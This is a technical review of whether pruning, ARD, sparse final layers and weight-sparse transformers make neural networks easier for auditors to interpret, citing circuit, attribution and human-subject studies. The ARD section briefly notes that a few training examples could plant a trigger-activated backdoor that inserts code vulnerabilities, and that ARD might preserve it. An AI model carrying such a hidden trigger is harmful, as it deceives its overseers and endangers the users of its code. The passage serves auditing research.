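Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, studied circuits in vision transformers, which process images with much the same components as language models. Most of the experiments used a pruning method called Wanda, which scores each weight by its size multiplied by the typical size of its input. Zhang then retrained the pruned networks and searched each one for class circuits. A class circuit is a small set of nodes, or activations at specified points in the network, that reproduces the network's decisions about one class when all the other nodes are replaced with averages. A circuit can be made smaller by letting it match its network's decisions less closely, so Zhang compared circuits that matched their own networks equally well.

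In the unpruned network, a circuit contained on average 15.0% of the 74,160 nodes. In networks with 70% or 90% of their weights pruned, the average was between 15.6% and 15.9%. Circuits in these networks had about a third and a ninth as many weights as those in the unpruned network, but only because pruning had removed weights everywhere. An auditor would still have to describe more than 11,000 nodes for a single class. The sizes depend on the search method, and with looser rules for replacing nodes, the pruned circuits could look smaller than the unpruned ones.

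The circuits did capture what each class depended on. Zhang pruned 70% of the weights without retraining, then restored only the pruned weights inside a class's original circuit. Across 100 classes, this undid 93% of the loss in log-probability, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%. For American alligators, pruning lowered accuracy from 92% to 48%, and restoring the circuit's weights brought it back to 92%.

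Pruning also made ablation less informative. When Zhang replaced a random 10% of the nodes with their averages, the unpruned network kept 76% of its accuracy. The networks with 70% of their weights removed kept about half, and those with 90% removed kept almost none. If nearly any ablation damages a network, the damage from one ablation is weak evidence of what the ablated nodes do.

Zhang suggests that pruning after training removes weights from a computation that dense training has already organised, and that training with sparse weights might organise it differently. Dhahri and colleagues fit the ARD precisions while the network is still learning, so their networks could develop simpler circuits than those Zhang found, but the number of weights alone is not enough to tell whether they do.

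### Comparisons of concepts and pixels

Pruning might also change the evidence a network uses to reach its decisions. Ghosh and Batmanghelich (2023), in *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis with Explainability Methods*, pruned networks that classify birds and skin lesions, removing 10% of the weights at a time. For each network, they read named concepts, such as the shape of the bill, from the activations and fitted a linear classifier to predict the class from those concepts. They listed the three concepts with the largest weights in the classifier.

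Pruning changed the lists. For the house sparrow, the original network's list was a grey breast, black upperparts and a mainly brown colour. With 23% of the weights left, a notched tail and a cone-shaped bill replaced the last two. For malignant skin lesions, the list came to include a typical pigment network, which is clinically irrelevant to malignancy and had been the top concept for benign lesions.

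These networks had also lost much of their accuracy. On birds, it fell from 84.8% to 48% by the time about 28% of the weights remained, so the new concepts may have appeared because the network was failing rather than because it was sparse. The linear classifier was also trained on the true labels, not on the network's own decisions, and at the same level of pruning it was right 66% of the time, compared with the network's 48%. It therefore indicates what information the activations contained, but not which concepts the network used.

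Pruning has done better in some tests of attribution maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced a prediction. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, found that light pruning improved both accuracy and the maps' agreement with labelled objects in two ResNets. The best levels were 15% and 25.8% sparsity, far below what ARD aims for, and in one vision transformer no level of pruning improved both. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) reports that moderate pruning of whole channels in a small ResNet made the maps sparser and better at reflecting the network's decisions.

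However, scores for such maps can mislead. A common test deletes pixels in the order given by the map, and scores the map higher if the network's confidence falls faster. Zhang found that the confidence of pruned networks fell faster even when pixels were deleted in random order. With 90% of the weights removed, the maps scored hardly better than random on this test. Even an accurate map shows only where the relevant pixels are, not what the network computes from them.

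### An interpretability collapse without pruned weights

Roy, Misra and Singh (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion, which they call interpretability collapse. They trained a network to compress and reconstruct computer-generated images of shapes with five or six known properties, such as size and position. They attached a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 units to one of the network's layers and, over 50 passes through the data, lowered the maximum number of units active on any one image from 500 to 50.

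By the end, 34% of the units were dead (active on fewer than one image in 1,000) on the simpler set of images and 63% on the more complex set. When a penalty on activations replaced the fixed limit, the figures were 42% and 91%, respectively. On the complex images, the number of units closely tied to a single property fell from 905 to 328. For the simpler images, the paper gives two conflicting final numbers, 1,188 and 328.

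Roy and colleagues varied activation sparsity and deleted no weights, so their results have little bearing on whether weight pruning or ARD makes a network readable. Dead units are also not necessarily bad for an auditor. The network reconstructed the images about as well as before, and a unit that never activates needs no explanation. ARD with one precision per unit removes such units on purpose. The loss of specialised units is more concerning, although 328 units are still many more than the six properties they had to represent. The definition of a dead unit matters for an audit, because a unit that activates on one image in 2,000 may be detecting something rare and important.

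### Images whose predictions change

Similar accuracy is not enough to justify auditing a pruned network in place of the dense one that people will use. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 copies of ResNet-50 for each level of magnitude pruning, and 30 without pruning. They counted the test images on which a pruned group's most common prediction differed from the unpruned group's. They also counted the classes whose accuracy changed significantly more or less than the overall accuracy. The unpruned networks were 76.68% accurate.

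| Change to the network | Accuracy (%) | Images with a new prediction, of 50,000 | Classes unequally affected, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46 | 1,819 | 68 |
| 50% of weights removed | 75.87 | 2,193 | 170 |
| 70% of weights removed | 75.02 | 3,073 | 372 |
| 90% of weights removed | 72.60 | 5,136 | 637 |
| Weights rounded to 16 bits | 76.65 | 2,019 | 58 |

The last row gives a rough idea of how much of the change is due to chance. Rounding weights to 16 bits should barely affect a network, so the roughly 2,000 changed predictions in that row are probably ordinary variation between groups of trained networks. A significance test at the 5% level would also flag about 50 classes by chance. By this standard, removing 30% of the weights had no clear effect, while removing 90% changed the predictions for about 3,000 more images than expected by chance.

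The affected images were difficult, and even unpruned networks classified only 39.8% of them correctly. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe a sample of 1,230 images without knowing which were affected. Among the affected images, 59% showed several objects, compared with 40% of the others, and 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9%. Many of the affected images therefore had no clear right answer. But among photographs of faces, those with uncommon attributes were disproportionately affected, which suggests that the extra weights of a dense network partly serve rare cases.

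Pruned networks were also less accurate on inputs unlike the training data. Removing 90% of the weights reduced accuracy, relative to the unpruned networks, by 40% on images with one kind of speckled noise and by 8% on images with altered brightness. An explanation of the pruned network could therefore be accurate for ordinary photographs but wrong about how the unpruned network handles damaged ones.

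*As easy as PIE* (Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on text. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the gentlest of its eight pruning methods changed the predictions of BERT, an early language model, on 3% of the examples when it removed 20% of the weights, and on 13% when it removed 90%. On two other tasks, which involved sorting documents into many categories, predictions changed in both common and rare categories. The affected texts tended to be longer and harder to read, so a category's rarity is at most part of the explanation.

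### Rare facts in pruned language models

Two studies from 2026 reached opposite conclusions about which facts larger language models lose when compressed. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) compared pruning with quantization, which stores weights less precisely, in three models with 8 to 9 billion weights. On a set of factual questions, even mild compression made 22 to 35% of previously correct answers wrong, although standard measures suggested little damage. Accuracy fell proportionally more for facts about well-known people and things than for facts about obscure ones.

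Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, found instead that models lose rare answers first. They damaged eight models in seven ways, including Wanda pruning, and counted how often each answer occurs in a large public collection of text. Among facts that the intact model knew, those with more common answers survived longer under every kind of damage. For questions about capital cities, survival depended on how often texts mention the capital, not how often they mention the country.

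This distinction could explain the disagreement, because Wu and colleagues grouped facts by the popularity of their subject, and a famous country may have a rarely mentioned capital. Wang and Bagci also object that the earlier study did not restrict the comparison to facts the intact model knew. That objection is weaker, since Wu and colleagues separately report losses among previously correct answers, and those losses were again smallest for obscure subjects on their main set of questions.

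*The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that heavily pruned models often fail to produce an answer that they can still pick from a list. A model's failure to answer is therefore poor evidence that pruning has removed the knowledge, which matters to an auditor who wants to rule out a dangerous capability. The auditor also can't rely on tests of a smaller model, because *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found that tolerance to compression at one size does not establish it at another.

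*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) found that rarely active features seemed to survive pruning better than common ones. After the smallest 30% of the weights in a small Gemma model were deleted, 76% of the rarest fifth of its features had a match in the pruned model, compared with 15% of the most common fifth. The features came from sparse autoencoders, one trained on each model from the same random start. With different random starts, two autoencoders trained on the same model shared fewer than 4% of their features. A rare feature gets little training and may stay close to its starting point, so many of the matches could come from the shared start. Features that survived had no more effect on the model's output than those that did not.

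### Rare behaviour under ARD

None of these studies used ARD, which has a different rule for deleting weights and may treat rare behaviour differently. In an idealised case with a single weight, suppose the weight matters on only three of a million training examples and raises the log-probability of the right answer by half a nat on each. The total improvement is 1.5 nats, above ARD's threshold of half a nat, so ARD keeps the weight. An ordinary accuracy test would not detect this improvement, which averages only 1.5 millionths of a nat per example.

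An improvement of 1.5 nats means that the weight's estimate is √3, or 1.73, standard errors from zero. ARD shrinks this estimate by a third, to 1.15 standard errors, and the shrunken weight still provides 1.33 of the 1.5 nats. The log evidence is only 0.45 nats higher with the weight than without it, so ARD favours keeping it only slightly. If the weight helped on only one of the three examples, its improvement would be exactly at the threshold and ARD would remove it.

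Magnitude pruning ranks weights by size alone, so it does not use this total. ARD therefore preserves rare behaviour better, but the low threshold that makes this possible also lets many spurious weights survive. The next table shows the effect of raising the threshold.

| Threshold | Total improvement must exceed | Examples needed, at half a nat each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard error (ARD) | 0.5 nats | 2 |
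| 2 standard errors | 2 nats | 5 |
| 3 standard errors | 4.5 nats | 10 |

The threshold of three standard errors removed nearly all the spurious weights in the linear example, but it would also remove the weight that helps on three examples. Pruning a model so that an auditor has fewer meaningless weights to inspect may therefore remove some of its rarest behaviour.

In a deep network, even ordinary ARD is less certain to protect the weight. If training uses random batches of 128 examples, at most three of the roughly 7,800 batches in each pass contain any of the three examples, and noise from the other batches may keep the weight from growing at all. The weight may also affect common inputs. If it raised the loss on the other examples by an average of two millionths of a nat, that would outweigh its entire benefit.

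ARD can preserve harmful rare behaviours as well as useful ones. Three training examples might teach a model to recognise a rare disease, or to insert a vulnerability into code when a certain phrase appears. ARD applies the same threshold to both, so an auditor cannot assume that ARD has removed a hidden behaviour just because few training examples support that behaviour.

ARD does not protect behaviour that is absent from the training data. If a weight affects none of the training examples, the evidence is the same for every prior variance, and the usual rule deletes the weight because keeping it does not increase the evidence. This matters most when someone applies ARD to an existing network using a narrower dataset than the original. A medical model pruned on the records of adults could lose weights that it needs only for children.

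ARD does not reliably remove unwanted behaviour on inputs absent from the training data either, because the weights responsible may also help with common inputs. For example, the shared network with four weights gives the wrong answer when both inputs are present because of weights that it also needs for the training cases.

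## A sparse final layer tested on people

Pruning whole image networks did not make their units easier to interpret. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) made only the last layer sparse and left the earlier layers unchanged. In their tests, people predicted what the network would do much better when shown parts of the sparse layer than when shown parts of the original one. The method used a penalty related to the lasso rather than ARD, so the result does not show that ARD would choose equally useful weights.

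### Refitting the last layer

ResNet-50 turns each image into 2,048 numbers, called deep features. Its last layer scores each class with a weighted sum of these features plus a constant. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, this layer has about two million weights, and each score uses every feature.

Wong and colleagues kept the deep features fixed and fitted a new last layer to them. For a single output with a squared-error loss, the new weights minimise

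(1/2N) ‖t − Φw − b‖² + λ [ a Σᵢ |wᵢ| + ½(1 − a) Σᵢ wᵢ² ]

where Φ holds the features of the N training examples, b is the constant, λ is the strength of the penalty and a, between 0 and 1, sets the mix of its two parts. The first part is the lasso penalty, which produces exact zeros. The second is the penalty used in weight decay. Together they form the elastic net. For classification, a log-likelihood takes the place of the squared error.

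The program solves this problem for 100 values of λ. It starts with a penalty so strong that every weight is zero and lowers it in steps to a thousandth of that strength, beginning each fit from the previous solution. From the resulting layers, the researchers chose the sparsest one whose accuracy on held-out data was within 5% of the best.

They then visualized the surviving features. For an image feature, a program generates a picture that activates the feature strongly, or marks the regions of a photograph that activate it most. For a text feature, it makes a word cloud from the words that raise or lower the activation most.

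### How much the top features carry

On ImageNet, the sparse layer used 20 to 30 features per class instead of 2,048, and accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.2%. Accuracy fell further, from 83.3% to 77.4%, for a network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of place. It rose from 72.7% to 77.1% for a classifier that detects insulting comments.

The researchers also measured the layer's accuracy with only its most heavily weighted features, and with only the others. They used the top five features as the first group for film reviews and the top ten for images.

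| Task | Layer | All features (%) | Top features only (%) | Other features only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Dense | 74.0 | 58.5 | 55.2 |
| ImageNet | Sparse | 72.2 | 69.8 | 10.8 |
| Ten kinds of place | Dense | 83.3 | 83.6 | 81.2 |
| Ten kinds of place | Sparse | 77.4 | 77.4 | 10.0 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | Dense | 91.5 | 53.1 | 91.3 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | Sparse | 90.4 | 90.4 | 50.9 |

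Guessing would give 50% accuracy on the film reviews, so the five features with the largest weights in the dense layer contributed almost nothing by themselves, and removing them barely mattered. An auditor who studied only those five would have learned very little about the classifier. For the ten kinds of place, the dense layer's top features were sufficient, but so were the others, so ablating either set would have made it look unnecessary. The sparse layers have hardly any of this redundancy, but their top five features were not always enough. A sparse classifier of severely toxic comments was 67.6% accurate with all its features and no better than chance with its top five.

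### Guessing which photograph the network prefers

Wong and colleagues' main test on people used a network trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to images. The pictures generated for such networks are easier to recognise than those for ordinary networks, which are often hard to make sense of. The sparse layer used about 39 features per class and was 57.7% accurate.

Each task showed participants five features that the layer used for one unnamed class, with their relative importance. The program picked the five at random from the features whose weight was more than 5% of the largest. Participants then chose which of three photographs best matched these features. The right answer was the photograph to which the network gave the highest probability for that class.

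The study covered 100 classes, with ten tasks per class for each of the two layers, or 2,000 tasks in all. Five workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website attempted each task, for four cents each. The paper does not report how many different people took part. The researchers combined the answers to each task by majority vote, weighted by the workers' confidence.

| Tasks | Dense layer (% correct) | Sparse layer (% correct) |
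|---|---|---|
| All | 35.6 | 63.0 |
| Right photograph belongs to the class | 44.0 | 72.2 |
| Right photograph belongs to another class | 30.6 | 57.3 |

Guessing would give 33.3%. The last row shows that participants could often predict the network's preference even when the network preferred a photograph of something else.

Both layers use the same deep features, so sparsity did not change what any feature responds to. One likely reason for the difference is that five features are a sizeable share of a list of about 39 but only a small part of what a dense layer uses. Showing participants the dense layer's top five features would have been a fairer test of what an auditor with limited time could learn from it, but the experiment did not do this. The test was easy in one respect, because the three photographs came from well-separated ranges of the network's probabilities, yet the combined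 answers were still wrong 37% of the time.

### Finding faults

The most useful result for auditing came from two classifiers of toxic comments. The first treated mentions of religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity, and the developers had trained the second to avoid this. Wong and colleagues fitted a sparse layer to the second classifier and found that it no longer counted such words as evidence of toxicity. But these words made up 43% of the words in the word clouds for features that indicated a harmless comment.

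This suggested that mentioning a religion could hide an insult from the classifier. The researchers added the word "christianity" to the end of comments that the classifier had correctly called toxic, and it then called 74.4% of them non-toxic. With the original dense layer, the label changed for 62.2%, so the prediction drawn from the sparse layer also held for the original network.

In a second study, workers saw photographs from two classes that strongly activated the same feature. They said whether the photographs shared a pattern, and whether the pattern belonged to the objects or to their surroundings. They identified a shared pattern in 20% more cases for the sparse layer than for the dense one. The patterns in the surroundings included chain-link fences for baseball players and water for snorkels. When the researchers edited these patterns into other photographs, the sparse network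 gave the predicted wrong answers, and the dense network sometimes did too.

The word clouds also helped to find single-word substitutions that could change a film review's predicted sentiment, such as replacing "likable" with "irritating". Substitutions chosen this way succeeded 73.1% of the time with the sparse layer and 52.2% with the dense one.

The sparse layer also helped explain mistakes. In the network used for the main test, setting one feature to zero corrected 26% of the misclassified images. The researchers showed workers some of these images without naming any class. The workers judged that the responsible feature's picture matched the image in 70.7% of cases, compared with 16.6% for a random feature. Many of these mistakes therefore had a cause people could see. This study had no dense layer for comparison, so it does not show how much sparsity contributed.

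### Why the last layer is readable, and what it hides

A weight in the last layer connects a feature that people can see pictures of to a class that already has a name, whereas a weight in the middle of a network connects two units that both still need interpreting. Because the last layer is linear, each feature adds its weight times its activation to the class score, regardless of the other features' activations. An auditor can therefore subtract one class's sum from another's, feature by feature, to see exactly which features made the difference.

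A sparse final layer doesn't show how the network computes each feature, because the more than 20 million weights in the earlier layers of ResNet-50 are as hard to interpret as before. A feature whose picture looks like water may also respond to something unrelated. As with named inputs, a weight of exactly zero rules out the influence of only that one feature, and another feature may carry the same information.

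A classifier's final step can be easy to read and still be misleading. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) examined vision transformers that present each decision as a sum of evidence from parts of the image, such as a bird's wing. The earlier layers mix information from the whole image, so evidence credited to the wing may come from elsewhere. When the researchers processed each part separately, accuracy on 200 bird species fell by between 33 and 82 percentage points. Retraining recovered only some of the loss, so the classifiers' unfamiliarity with separate parts cannot fully explain it.

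Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *QPM*, point out a different weakness. If each class uses few features but the total is unrestricted, many features serve only one class. Saying that the network recognised a sparrow because its sparrow feature was active explains nothing. In their comparison, the solver of Wong and colleagues, set to about five features per class, used 809 features for 200 bird species, so each feature served about 1.2 species on average. Norrenbrock and colleagues instead allow 50 features in total, so each serves 20 species on average, and retrain the network to use them. Two similar classes then differ in only a few features, which makes them easy to compare.

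### ARD in place of the elastic net

For linear regression, ARD can start from a lasso solution and improve on it. In the algorithm of Wipf and Nagarajan, each round solves a lasso problem with a separate penalty for each weight:

minimise ‖t − Φw‖² + 2σ² Σᵢ √uᵢ |wᵢ|

The program then sets each prior variance vᵢ to |wᵢ|/√uᵢ, recomputes C, and sets uᵢ to φᵢᵀC⁻¹φᵢ for the next round. If every uᵢ starts at 1, the first round is an ordinary lasso. For one weight with an estimate of 2 and a standard error of 1, the lasso gives 1, and the following rounds give 1.29, 1.41 and 1.45, approaching the ARD value of 1.5. An estimate of 0.8 becomes zero in the first round and stays zero.

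Applying ARD to a classification layer would require approximating the evidence, and it might leave far too many features to show to people. If only 20 of 2,048 features had a real effect on a class, ARD would also keep about 640 of the others, at the 32% rate that Rudy and Sapsis calculated for linear models with orthogonal features. With the elastic net, the researchers could choose how much accuracy to give up for a shorter list of features.

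The methods also treat correlated features differently. The lasso tends to select one of them fairly arbitrarily, as *Sparse Learning for Variable Selection with Structures and Nonlinearities* (2019) explains, and small changes in the data can change which one. The elastic net's squared penalty counteracts this. If two identical features need a total weight of 1.5, putting it all on one gives a sum of squares of 2.25, while splitting it equally gives 1.125. The elastic net therefore keeps both, whereas ARD, as with the two thermometers, scores keeping one and keeping both equally well.

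*Sparse Bayesian Learning via Stepwise Regression* (2021) summarises work in which ARD usually recovered sparse signals better than lasso-type methods, especially when features overlapped strongly. But that work assumes there is a true set of weights to recover, and a layer fitted to learned features need not have one. Suppose the dense layer uses two features that respond to water. If ARD keeps only one, an auditor who tests that feature alone will underestimate how much the dense network depends on water.

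Hu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation and Interpretability via Bayesian Non-negative Decision Layer*, tested a different Bayesian layer, with Gamma priors and no negative weights. On ImageNet, it was 75.7% accurate with 0.24% of the weights, or about five features per class. At equal sparsity, it was generally more accurate than Wong and colleagues' layer. However, the number of weights kept depended on a cut-off the researchers set, not on the evidence. They judged interpretability by example pictures and a statistical measure of how distinct the features were, and neither shows whether people could predict the network's behaviour.

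### Pruning separately for each image

*SPADE* (Soltani Moakhar, Iofinova and colleagues, 2023) prunes the whole network, but for one image at a time. It makes slightly altered versions of the image and records each layer's inputs and outputs, then finds sparse weights for each layer that nearly reproduce those outputs. Researchers apply their usual interpretation tools to the pruned copy of the network, while the original stays in use. If the image shows a cat, a unit that responds to both cars and cats should keep mainly its cat-related connections.

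To test this, the researchers trained a network to misclassify photographs containing certain emoji, so that they knew which pixels caused the mistake. They scored ten kinds of attribution map by how well each ranked the emoji's pixels above the rest, where 100% is perfect and 50% is chance. The average score was 91.0% for the original network, 91.5% with the sparse last layer of Wong and colleagues, and 96.6% with SPADE.

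They also collected 746 ratings of misclassified photographs from 24 volunteers. Each volunteer saw a picture generated for either the correct class or the class the network had predicted, and chose which of two marked regions had activated that class. With SPADE, 69.8% of the choices matched the reference answer, compared with 56.7% without it. The reference answer came from another attribution method applied to the original network, so it was only an estimate.

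SPADE can help explain a known mistake, but it gives an auditor no guarantee about other inputs, because a connection pruned for one photograph may be essential for another. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues say that SPADE is not designed to reveal the circuit that activates a concept.

### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

More recent tests on people have measured other things. In *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (2026), 32 participants judged whether a highlighted region was a valid part of a named concept. They approved the method's learned connections more often than connections based on which features occur together. This shows that the connections seem sensible, but it doesn't show that people can use them to predict what a network will do.

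People can often predict a good classifier's output by solving the task themselves, which makes it harder to test whether an explanation helps them predict it. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), the classifiers were right on 80 to 90% of the test items, so someone who knew the right answers could do well without any explanation. Participants therefore first classified the texts unaided, as a baseline. Wong and colleagues avoided the problem by not naming the class.

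Some researchers now use language models in place of human participants, as in *ConSim* (2025). This makes large tests cheap, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can bypass the explanations. A high score is then weak evidence that an explanation would help a person.

People who can predict a model's output may still not notice when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people, using linear models that predicted apartment prices from two or eight features. All participants saw the same predictions, but only some saw the weights. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model predicted its output best. Yet in the first experiment, people who saw the weights were less likely to correct the model's large errors on unusual apartments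 with more bathrooms than bedrooms.

The researchers suspected that the extra detail had distracted people from the unusual apartments. When they added a note explaining what was odd about these apartments, the disadvantage essentially disappeared. The participants were not trained auditors, but auditors face a harder version of the same problem, because there may be nobody who knows in advance which inputs are unusual in a way that matters.

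## Transformers trained with almost all weights at zero

Making only the final layer of a network sparse does not make the earlier layers easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI made every layer of a language model sparse during training (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). They found circuits small enough to draw in full, and used one to correctly predict mistakes the model would make. This is the best evidence so far that the remaining weights can form a mechanism a person can read, although the method kept the largest weights rather than using ARD to choose them.

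### Training with a fixed number of weights

A transformer stores a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and each place in the list is a channel. Attention heads and layers of neurons (MLP layers) alternate, reading some channels and adding their results to others. Most of the models that Gao and colleagues trained had eight layers and 2,048 channels. The training data was Python code written by GPT-4 models, including 10 billion tokens of deliberately simple and repetitive code.

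After every training step, the program keeps only the k largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero, which is known as top-k sparsity. Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its weights, and that fraction falls steadily from 100% during the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The program still calculates updates for the weights at zero, so one of them can return if an update makes it larger than a weight that was kept.

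The models' activations are also mildly sparse, because at most points in the network only the largest quarter pass to the next step. One part of each model stays dense, a table of how likely each token is to follow the one before it. This table is easy to understand, and with it the sparse weights do not have to store these frequencies.

### Finding circuits for twenty tasks

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which a model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one task, it must close a string with a single or a double quote. In another, it must remember whether a variable holds a set or a string.

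Each circuit is a graph whose nodes are single neurons, single channels of attention heads, and the points where a layer reads or writes a residual channel, and whose edges are single non-zero weights. To find the circuit for a task, a program gives every node an on/off switch and trains the switches to keep the task loss low with as few nodes on as possible. Switching a node off fixes its activation at its average over the training data. The switches have the same settings for every prompt and token, so the circuit has to work for the whole task. It usually has to reach a loss of 0.15 nats, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. Guessing between two answers gives a loss of 0.69 nats.

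At any given task loss, circuits in a sparse model had on average about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model that predicted ordinary code equally well. Part of this difference comes from how edges are counted. The program selects nodes and counts every nonzero weight between them as an edge. In a dense model this includes all the weights between the selected nodes, while in a sparse model most of those weights are zero. The ratio therefore does not show that sparse circuits have fewer nodes. Circuits in the pruned vision transformers that Zhang studied also had fewer weights, but about as many nodes as before pruning.

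This procedure ensures that each circuit is sufficient for its task. Gao and colleagues also tested whether the circuits are necessary. When they fixed a circuit's nodes at their averages and left the rest of the model intact, performance on the task fell severely.

A common alternative ablation swaps in activations from a paired prompt with a different answer. In the task about sets and strings, both prompts use the same variable name, so this swap would miss the part of the circuit that copies the name. Replacing activations with their averages reveals that part, but Gao and colleagues accept that this is still a lenient test. A stricter test, causal scrubbing, replaces the activation of a supposedly irrelevant node with its value on other text. The circuits did much worse on this test, and Gao and colleagues do not describe them as fully faithful. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims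 Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, add that whether two of these sparse models appear to share a circuit depends on the method of extraction and comparison.

### A circuit that closes strings

Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. They removed leftover nodes by hand and checked their descriptions of the circuits by changing activations.

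The clearest circuit selects the quotation mark that should close a string. It relies on an attention head, in which each token has a key and a value, and the current token has a query. The head averages the values, giving the most weight to tokens whose keys best match the query.

Suppose the code so far is an opening double quote followed by a few words. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive for both types of opening quote, so it detects that a string has begun. Another neuron is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so its sign gives the type. In layer 10, an attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value. The query at the last token is always the same positive number, so the head gives most of its weight to the opening quote, however many words come in between. The head copies the type to the last token, where a positive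 value makes a closing double quote more likely and a negative value a closing single quote.

The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its two neurons, query-key channel and value channel have 41 edges in total, so most of their connections play no part in this task. Because 41 is still small, Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could have worked out the circuit without knowing the task. That would help an auditor, who has no complete list of behaviours to look for. Each edge is one weight, and *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) proposes that single weights have meanings of their own.

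The quote-type neuron resembles the shared unit in the four-weight example because it stores two features as opposite signs of one number. If the head gave equal weight to an earlier single quote and a later double quote, the two would cancel. The nine edges also include no step to remove the signal after a string closes. Yet on ordinary code, the head's output is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. Other connections presumably handle these cases. If so, the nine edges explain how the model does the task but not everything the same nodes do.

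### A circuit that counts brackets

In another task, the model has to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. A value channel in layer 2 detects opening brackets. The query of its attention head is nearly zero and the keys are constant, so the head weights every token equally and outputs the detector's average over the text so far. This average goes into a residual channel that represents nesting depth. A head in layer 4 then makes two closing brackets more likely only if the depth value is above a threshold.

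This description predicts that the model will misread some long nested lists as flat, because extra tokens lower the average. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1 and the threshold is 0.08. A flat list with one opening bracket among 20 tokens has an average of 0.05, and a nested list with two among 20 has an average of 0.10, so the model closes both correctly. But a nested list with two opening brackets among 40 tokens also has an average of 0.05, so the model would mistake it for a flat list.

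Gao and colleagues found this in the full, unpruned model, which failed to close both brackets of long nested lists. The failures varied with the value in the depth channel. They also made the model close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list. Long lists caused the same mistake in dense models of similar ability.

The description is far from complete, however. The simplified drawing has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but the six channels it relies on have 283 edges to the rest of the model. Gao and colleagues also left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have another 1,217 edges. They considered these parts redundant and rescaled two activations to compensate for leaving them out. One omitted part, in layer 3, mostly amplifies the depth signal. A simple function of the earlier signal approximates this part's contribution to the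 depth channel well, but not exactly. Substituting the function raised the model's loss by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 for setting the contribution to zero.

The third circuit tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines its type. When the variable appears again, a later head uses the name to find that place and copies the type. The table compares the three circuits.

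| Circuit | Edges in the description | Edges of the nodes described | Could someone trace it without knowing the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing strings | 9 | 41 | Probably |
| Counting brackets | 4 | 283, plus 1,217 from omitted parts | Probably not |
| Type of a variable | Not given | 100 | Perhaps not |

The last column gives the judgement of Gao and colleagues. They expect only one of the three circuits to be traceable in this way, even though the models were built to be readable and the circuits were chosen for their simplicity.

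### Cost and scale

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to use. Graphics processors multiply solid blocks of numbers quickly but lose that speed when they have to skip scattered zeros. The H100 chip does dense matrix multiplication about 16 times as fast as other arithmetic. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help, but not enough for sparse models to catch up with dense ones. They conclude that nobody is likely to train the most capable models this way.

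Some nodes are still polysemantic, especially in circuits for harder tasks, where a concept may also be spread over several nodes. Other nodes, such as the depth channel, carry information in how strongly they activate, so an explanation has to cover the size of the activation as well as when it occurs. Gao and colleagues tested how much this matters by restricting every node in a circuit to two possible values. Among models of a given size, those with more non-zero weights generally had circuits that tolerated this restriction better. On this measure, sparser weights made the models harder to interpret, although they made the circuits smaller.

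Gao and colleagues had difficulty scaling the models beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them interpretable, and Barez and colleagues still listed this as a challenge in November 2026. Training on more data lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted, even though they are much smaller than leading models.

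### Why width matters

In a model of fixed size, deleting more weights made the circuits smaller but raised the loss. Gao and colleagues got both smaller circuits and a lower loss by making the model wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same. Suppose 40,000 weights connect 1,000 channels to 1,000 neurons, so that each neuron has 40 inputs on average. With 4,000 channels and 4,000 neurons, the same 40,000 weights give each neuron an average of only 10 inputs, and training can choose from many more possible connections.

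The wider model has a longer description, even though its circuits are easier to read. With 10 million non-zero weights, listing their positions takes about 4.7 bits per weight if there are 100 million possible positions, and 8.1 bits if there are a billion. Selecting models only by shortest description could therefore favor the less readable one.

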